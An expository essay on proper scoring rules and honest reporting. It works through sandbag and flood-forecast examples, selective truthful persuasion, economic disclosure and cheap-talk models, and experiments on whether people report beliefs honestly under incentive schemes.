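Suppose Bob has to decide how many sandbags to put out. The right number, b(s), depends on the state s: it is 0 if there is no flood, 60 for a minor flood and 180 for a major one. If he puts out x sandbags, his loss is ½w(s)(x − b(s))². The weight w(s) is the sharpness of his utility, which measures how fast the loss grows as x moves away from b(s). It is 1 for no flood or a minor flood, and 5 for a major one.

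His expected loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where the expected value of w(s)(b(s) − x) is zero. Under Alice's belief, this happens at x = 110 sandbags, where w(s)(b(s) − x) is −110 without a flood, −50 for a minor flood and 350 for a major one. Its expected value is −55 − 15 + 70 = 0.

Alice now tells Bob that she expects this quantity to be zero. After updating, he expects the same, so 110 sandbags is also the best choice under his belief. This holds for any prior compatible with some belief that matches the message. The table compares this message with others when Bob's prior is 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02.

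| Message | Bob's belief afterwards | Relative entropy from Alice's belief | Sandbags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900, 0.080, 0.020 | 0.563 | 21 |
| Expected severity is 0.7 | 0.542, 0.216, 0.242 | 0.020 | 117 |
| Expected value of the sandbag quantity is 0 | 0.685, 0.087, 0.228 | 0.189 | 110 |
| Her whole belief | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0 | 110 |

The message about sandbags gives Bob less information than the one about severity, but leads him to the better decision. It amounts to advising him to put out 110 sandbags. He still thinks the chance of a flood is only 31%, while Alice thinks it is 50%, so he would make mistakes if he used his new belief for anything else.

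Enßlin and colleagues extend this to utilities that fall off more steeply than a square. For example, if the loss grows with the fourth power of the error and the best action for a known s is s itself, Alice's message concerns the cube of the difference between s and the best action under her belief. She can instead send the expected values of s, s² and s³ and let Bob work out the action. Neither message contains her whole belief, but a supportive sender who knows exactly what the receiver wants has no reason to be proper in the full sense.

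### When she knows only how much precision matters

Now suppose Alice does not know how many sandbags Bob needs in any of the three cases. She knows only that the weights are 1, 1 and 5, meaning that a wrong number would hurt him most in a major flood. Enßlin and colleagues show that she should then make Bob's reweighted belief as close as possible to her own in squared distance.

As before, r is Alice's reweighted belief and W the average weight under her original belief, while a is now Bob's reweighted belief after the message. Bob knows his own needs, so he minimises his expected loss by choosing

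x = Σ a(s) b(s)

Alice's expectation of his loss, if his needs were b(s), is

½W Σ r(s) (x − b(s))²

The sum splits into two parts. One is the variance of b under r, which her message cannot affect. The other is the squared difference between x and Σ r b, the action that would be best by her belief. Substituting Bob's choice of x turns that difference into

Σ (a(s) − r(s)) b(s)

Alice does not know b, so she has to average the square of this over everything it might be. Assume that she expects the same value of b in every situation, is equally uncertain about each, with variance γ², and thinks that learning one would tell her nothing about the others. The common expected value then cancels, because the differences a − r sum to zero. The products of different situations average out, which leaves

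expected loss = constant + ½Wγ² Σ (a − r)²

The values of W and γ affect only the size of the loss, so Alice minimises Σ(a − r)² without having to know γ.

This is the squared distance of the Brier score, applied to reweighted distributions. Up to a constant factor, it is also the expected extra loss under Holzmann and Klar's version of the outcome-weighted Brier score, which they built to restore propriety. Here the same formula follows from wanting Bob to act well.

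The weights can reverse Alice's choice between two imperfect reports. The table assumes that Bob adopts whichever one she sends.

| Report (no flood, minor, major) | After reweighting | Ordinary relative entropy | Squared distance after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.361, 0.083, 0.556 | 0.077 | 0.014 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.357, 0.286, 0.357 | 0.052 | 0.060 |

The first report is right about major floods and wrong about the other two outcomes. The second halves the chance of a major flood. Ordinary relative entropy favours the second report, but the squared-distance rule favours the first, because Bob needs the most precision in a major flood. Relative attention entropy also favours the first, by 0.043 to 0.086. Like ordinary relative entropy, it penalises small errors about probable outcomes less than the squared distance does, but here the probable outcomes are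 those with a large share of the reweighted belief.

If all the weights are equal, the rule also gives Alice a broad message in the two-peaked example. The bell curve with the lowest squared distance from the belief is centred at 0 and has a variance of about 17, which is larger than the variance of 10 that moment matching gives.

### Why an unknown use favours the full report

When all the weights are positive, the squared distance is zero only if Bob's belief equals Alice's, so her best message is her whole belief. If she knew his needs, one expected value would be enough. But his needs could be anything, so an error in any of the probabilities might lead him to a worse action, and she can rule that out only by sending her whole belief. Enßlin and colleagues thus derive propriety, which derivations of scoring rules have to assume.

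The squared-distance rule depends on several assumptions:

- Bob trusts Alice, updates as she expects, and then takes the action that is best by his new belief.
- In each situation, he has a single best action, and his loss grows with the square of the distance from it.
- Alice knows the weights, at least relative to one another.
- What she thinks about his needs is independent of what she thinks will happen.
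- His best actions in different situations have the same expected value and the same variance, and are independent of one another.

Enßlin and colleagues wrongly conclude that without the last assumption, Alice may do best to send Bob a deliberately biased message. Their formula for the expected loss requires averaging b² over Alice's reweighted belief, but in the next step they average it over Bob's. This makes a constant appear to depend on the message, and correcting the error removes the bias.

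A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. If Bob shares Alice's belief, he will choose the action that is best for his needs according to that belief, whatever those needs are, so she can't expect a better result from any other message. Full honesty is therefore optimal for any supportive sender, even if the loss isn't quadratic, provided that what she knows about Bob's needs is unrelated to what will happen.

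Dropping the last assumption does change which compromise is best when she cannot send everything. If she has a different expected value b̄(s) and variance γ(s)² for each situation, but still treats them as independent, she should minimise

(Σ (a − r) b̄)² + Σ γ² (a − r)²

The first term is the squared error in the action she expects Bob to need, and the second allows for her uncertainty about it. Suppose she expects him to need 0, 60 and 180 sandbags, and is uncertain by 20 in each case. The report that halves the chance of a major flood is then 27 times as bad as the other one, compared with about four times when she had no idea what he needed. If her uncertainty is zero, only the first term remains, and a single expected value can make that term zero, as when she knew his utility.

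Independence is the least plausible of these assumptions for a quantity such as a river level. It would mean that knowing what Bob should do at 2.00 metres tells Alice nothing about what he should do at 2.01. Suppose instead that his best action changes from one level to the next by random steps, which are independent of one another and equally variable. The error in his action is then a sum of those steps, each multiplied by the difference between the two reweighted probabilities of a level no higher than that point. Averaging its square gives, up to a constant factor,

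∫ (F_a(z) − F_r(z))² dz

where F_a(z) and F_r(z) are the probabilities of a level no higher than z under a and r. This is the expected extra loss under the continuous ranked probability score, applied to the reweighted distributions. Alice should then prefer a report that puts the river slightly too high to one that puts it far too high, because Bob's best actions at neighbouring levels are likely to be similar.

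## Honest reporters with interests of their own

Alice can steer Bob without saying anything false. In the sandbag example, he would put out 110 sandbags if she told him her whole belief. The table shows what he does if he starts from the same prior as before and she tells him only one thing.

| True statement | Sandbags |
|---|---|
| The chance of some flood is 50% | 81 |
| The chance of a major flood is 20% | 102 |
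| The expected severity is 0.7 | 117 |

If Alice sells sandbags, she will talk about severity. If she has to carry them, she will talk about the chance of some flood.

A truthful reporter states only what she believes, while an honest report, in the sense used so far, gives her whole belief. A reporter can therefore be truthful without being honest, by leaving out part of what she believes. A proper scoring rule rewards her for being honest, but she may have other interests that outweigh that reward.

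Lying would give Alice more control. To make Bob put out 150 sandbags, she can claim that she expects w(s)(b(s) − 150) to be zero, where b(s) is the right number of sandbags and w(s) is the sharpness of his utility. She actually expects it to be −72. Enßlin and colleagues point out that this lie works whatever Bob believed beforehand, so she needs to know only his interests. If she is truthful but selective, she also needs to know his prior, because the same true statement moves different priors by different amounts. They nevertheless assume that she never lies, because Bob might catch her and then ignore or punish her.

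### Steering an action with a true statement

Enßlin and colleagues work through an example on a plane, which can be pictured as a map. An incident will happen at an unknown point s, and Bob has to choose a point a to wait at. His loss is the squared distance between a and s. Alice would prefer him to wait at s rotated around the origin by an angle φ. She expects the incident 1 kilometre east of the origin, at (1, 0). Bob expects it at the origin, with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre in every direction.

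Suppose Alice picks a direction at an angle α from east and tells Bob how far in that direction she expects the incident to be. The truthful answer is cos α kilometres. Bob updates by maximum entropy, so he shifts his expectation by that distance in that direction and waits there. If she picks north-east, she says 0.71 kilometres and he goes to (0.5, 0.5).

Whatever direction Alice picks, Bob ends up on the circle whose diameter runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Her best choice brings him to the point on this circle nearest to her preferred point, (cos φ, sin φ). The line from the circle's centre to her preferred point makes an angle of 2α with east, which determines α. The table gives each person's extra loss compared with the point that would suit them best under Alice's belief. If she says nothing, each has an extra loss of 1.

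| Angle φ | Best α | Bob's action | Alice's extra loss | Bob's extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 9.9° | (0.97, 0.17) | 0.0002 | 0.03 |
| 60° | 45° | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 90° | 58.3° | (0.28, 0.45) | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 180° | 90° | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Enßlin and colleagues instead conclude that the best α is always φ/2. At 90°, this would send Bob to (0.5, 0.5), where he and Alice both lose 0.5, and they call the result a perfect compromise. But when they maximise Alice's utility, they treat the distance Bob moves as fixed, although it is cos α and so depends on her choice. Correcting this gives the values in the table. The corrected compromise is uneven, especially when the interests differ only slightly. At 10°, Alice gets almost exactly what she wants, and Bob's extra loss is about 130 times hers.

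Their result for opposite interests still holds after the correction. At 180°, Alice tells Bob that she expects the incident to be neither north nor south of the origin, which he already expected.

All these messages are linear, since each concerns a distance in one direction. Enßlin and colleagues show that a non-linear message could serve Alice better at 90°, but they don't specify its form and expect it to bring Bob only a bit closer to her preferred point. A construction that isn't in their paper brings him almost to that point.

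Suppose Alice is practically certain that the incident will happen inside a disc of radius 0.1 kilometres around (1, 0). She tells Bob to take the incident's distance north of the origin, add 1 if it happens inside the disc, and that she expects the total to be 1. Her statement is true, because she expects a distance of 0 and is practically sure of the added 1. But Bob had given the disc a probability of only 0.3%, so the smallest change of belief that brings his expected total to 1 shifts nearly all his probability north, and he waits at about (0, 0.995). His extra loss is almost 2, the same as if Alice had lied and twice what it would have been had she said nothing. A similar message works at any other angle, including 180°.

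### Receivers who ask why

The construction works because Bob never asks why Alice chose such an odd topic. Even with linear messages, he could undo her selection if he knew her interests. At 90°, he would know that she picks a direction 58.3° anticlockwise of the one in which she expects the incident, and that she states only 0.53 times the true distance. He could then correct both and recover her expected point exactly. Alice would foresee this and choose another message, which he would again try to interpret.

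Enßlin and colleagues discuss suspicion only for cases where Alice and Bob deal with each other repeatedly. Bob may notice that incidents keep happening to one side of where Alice's advice pointed, and then doubt her competence or her intentions. He could threaten to ignore her advice, or even act against it, until she adopts his interests. Such a threat seems realistic for large conflicts of interest, but small ones are hard to detect. If the incidents scatter by about 30° around the direction Alice expects, Bob typically needs about 35 of them to detect a 10° rotation at the 5% significance level.

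Economists have studied receivers who take the sender's motives into account from the start. Their results depend mainly on whether the sender can prove what she says and whether she can commit in advance.

In the disclosure models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981, the sender can prove her statements or stay silent, but cannot lie. Suppose house sellers hold certified surveys that put the yearly flood risk at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, with equal frequency. If nobody showed a survey, buyers would assume 25%, so sellers with 10% or 20% would show theirs. Buyers would then take silence to mean 35% on average, so sellers with 30% would show theirs too. That would leave only sellers with 40% silent, and buyers would know it, so no seller could hide her risk by withholding her survey.

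The argument requires buyers to know that the seller has a survey. If half the sellers have none, those whose surveys show a risk of 30% or 40% can stay silent, and buyers can't tell them from sellers without a survey. Buyers then estimate a silent seller's risk at about 28%, which is below both figures.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) studied cheap talk, in which a sender's statements affect payoffs only through the receiver's action, and the receiver cannot check them. Suppose the receiver's best action equals a quantity between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the sender, who knows the quantity, always wants an action 0.1 higher. Both have squared losses. Exact numbers cannot be credible, because the sender would exaggerate if the receiver believed them. The most the sender can convey is whether the quantity is above or below 0.3. The receiver responds with 0.65 or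 0.15, and a sender who knows that the value is exactly 0.3, and so wants 0.4, is indifferent between the two. When the difference in interests is smaller, the sender can convey finer intervals. When it is 0.25 or more, the sender can convey nothing.

In the Bayesian persuasion model of Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow (2011), before the sender learns the facts, she commits to a rule for what she will reveal. Their example is a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor commits to an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Half of those it incriminates are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, or 60% of defendants. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and interprets the evidence correctly.

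A receiver who asks why the sender chose a particular report can therefore limit the damage from selective reporting, but not always prevent it. In all three models, his beliefs are right on average, so nobody can fool him systematically the way Alice fools Bob with the disc. The model of Enßlin and colleagues fits a trusting receiver who knows nothing about the sender's interests. The economists' models are more plausible for a public weather service whose audience has long suspected it of erring on the side of caution.

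### How a score competes with a side benefit

A reporter who faces a proper scoring rule may also have an outside interest in what she reports. Her report then depends on the relative size of the two incentives.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a flood is p and reports q. She pays a squared loss of b(q − y)², where y is 1 if there is a flood and 0 if not. She also has an interest in a flood insurance business, and gains k for each unit of stated probability. Her expected loss, less the gain, is

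b[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] − kq

Its slope in q is 2b(q − p) − k, which vanishes at

q = p + k/(2b)

She therefore overstates every risk by the same amount, up to the limit of 100%. For the logarithmic loss multiplied by b, the slope is b(q − p)/(q(1 − q)) − k, so the best report satisfies

q = p + k q(1 − q)/b

The shift is now largest for mid-range probabilities and shrinks towards 0 and 1. A proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of decision losses. In general, the shift equals k divided by the score's weight on the threshold q, and both formulas are special cases of this.

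The table uses k = 0.2, with b = 2 for the squared loss and b = 1 for the logarithmic loss. These values of b make the two losses equally strong at 50%.

| Belief | Report under squared loss | Report under logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 25% | 23.6% |
| 50% | 55% | 55.0% |
| 97% | 100% | 97.5% |

Reporters distort small probabilities much less under the logarithmic score than under the squared loss. Under the squared loss, they report a 1% risk as 6%, which could easily change what a dam operator does.

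A river authority can make the distortion as small as it likes by raising b, but this may be expensive. If the forecaster gains $1 for each percentage point she adds, k is $100. Under the squared loss, the authority must then set b at $5,000 to keep the shift to one percentage point, so she could lose $5,000 on a single forecast. Readers who know k and b can instead subtract the shift from her report, except where the report has reached 100%.

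Readers cannot undo the distortion if the forecaster benefits only when her report reaches a threshold. Suppose she wants people to evacuate, which they do if she reports at least 50%, and this is worth 0.04 to her. With b = 1, raising her report from p to 50% lowers her expected score by (0.5 − p)². Her motives may be good, but she will report 50% whenever she believes the risk is between 30% and 50%, so readers cannot tell which of these beliefs she holds.

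### Risk aversion and contests

A forecaster may also misreport because of how her score is converted into money or prizes. Under the squared loss, a report of 50% gets the same score whether or not there is a flood. A risk-averse forecaster will give up some expected money for this certainty, so she moves her report towards 50%, as in Bickel's calculations.

Paying in lottery tickets removes this motive in theory. The score determines only the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize, so anyone who wants the prize should maximise that chance, whatever her attitude to risk. Hossain and Okui proposed such a method in 2013 and called it the binarized scoring rule.

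A contest with a single prize can tempt forecasters to misreport their beliefs, even under a proper score. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that a flood has a 60% chance, and the one with the best score wins the prize. If all ten report 60%, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them reports 61% instead, she wins whenever there is a flood, so her chance rises to 60%. This is true under any proper score that improves with the probability given to what happened. Once others copy her, the best report may be below 60%, since the only forecaster to report below 60% wins whenever there is no flood, which is 40% of the time.

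The contest's organiser can also make honesty optimal again by holding a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning falls in proportion to her own loss. But the best forecaster will then often not win.

### Do people report honestly under a proper rule?

The lottery method should produce honest reports from almost anyone, so it is a good way to test whether people respond to a proper rule as the theory predicts. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) reports such a test with students at the University of Pittsburgh.

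In each of ten rounds, the computer chose a red or a blue urn at random. Participants saw on screen the chance that the urn was red (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) and were then asked to report it, so the experimenters could tell whether a report was false. A participant who reported q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. All participants read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning.

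The groups had 59 or 60 people each and differed only in what else they learned about the payment. One group saw the chances of winning for every report they considered. A second group also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third read only a verbal description of the payment rule, and a fourth received no details. The table gives the share of false reports.

| Information about payment | All rounds | Chance of 50% | Other chances |
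|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Chances of winning and calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Verbal description | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Participants were thus about twice as likely to report falsely when they could see the incentives meant to make them honest. Only 15% of those who saw the incentives reported correctly in every round, compared with 50% of those who received no details. The false reports were off by 17 percentage points on average.

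When the chance was not 50%, participants who saw the figures also moved their report towards 50% more often, in 28.3% of cases against 5.8% for those without details. Moves towards the nearer extreme differed much less, at 17.2% and 10.8%.

In another group, participants started without details but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. As they gained experience with the rule, their share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

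The figures on the screen show why people are tempted to report closer to 50%. If the chance of red is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these chances to 91% and 51%. Giving up 5 points to gain 15 looks attractive, although the overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. Danz and colleagues estimate from the differences between the groups that about 38% of the false reports came from the task itself, such as confusion about the question. They attribute 25% to difficulty in combining the two chances and 37% to other features of the incentives, such as a wish to hedge. Measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

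The incentive to be honest was also tiny. Participants were paid for only one of three answers in two of the ten rounds, so each answer had a one-in-fifteen chance of counting. Reporting 70% instead of 80% therefore cost about half a cent on average. By the formula for the squared loss, a side benefit of about a tenth of a cent per percentage point would be enough to cause this shift. The experiment does not show how people would behave if a false report cost them a day's pay.

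The bias can still change the conclusions of research. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, in which participants stated how likely they were to come first in a group of four. When participants were not shown the payment details, men put their chances about 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance, as in the original study. When they were shown the details, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant, because the men's reports had moved towards the centre.

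Other work supports this finding, but less strongly than it appears to. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the bias towards the centre, but only by reanalysing the original data. Danz and colleagues found a similar effect online for the ordinary squared score, paid in money. When the chance was not 50%, 39.2% of reports were false with payment details and 25.6% without. Independent support comes from conference slides by Sun (2022), *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, which report that participants gave more false answers after learning the incentives of another truth-inducing method, in which a random draw decides between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds. Sun attributes this to misunderstanding, since participants spent as much time on the task as before. Danz, Vesterlund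 and Wilson (2024) review such tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

Someone who wants honest answers from inexperienced people should therefore probably tell them that honesty pays and leave out the table of payoffs. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding the incentives, since experimental economists normally want participants to know what they are choosing between. The verbal description is a reasonable compromise, because it lets anyone who wants to work out the incentives do so, and it did not lead to a significantly higher share of false reports than giving no details. It would be harder to use with professional forecasters, who see their scores year after year and will learn the incentives anyway.
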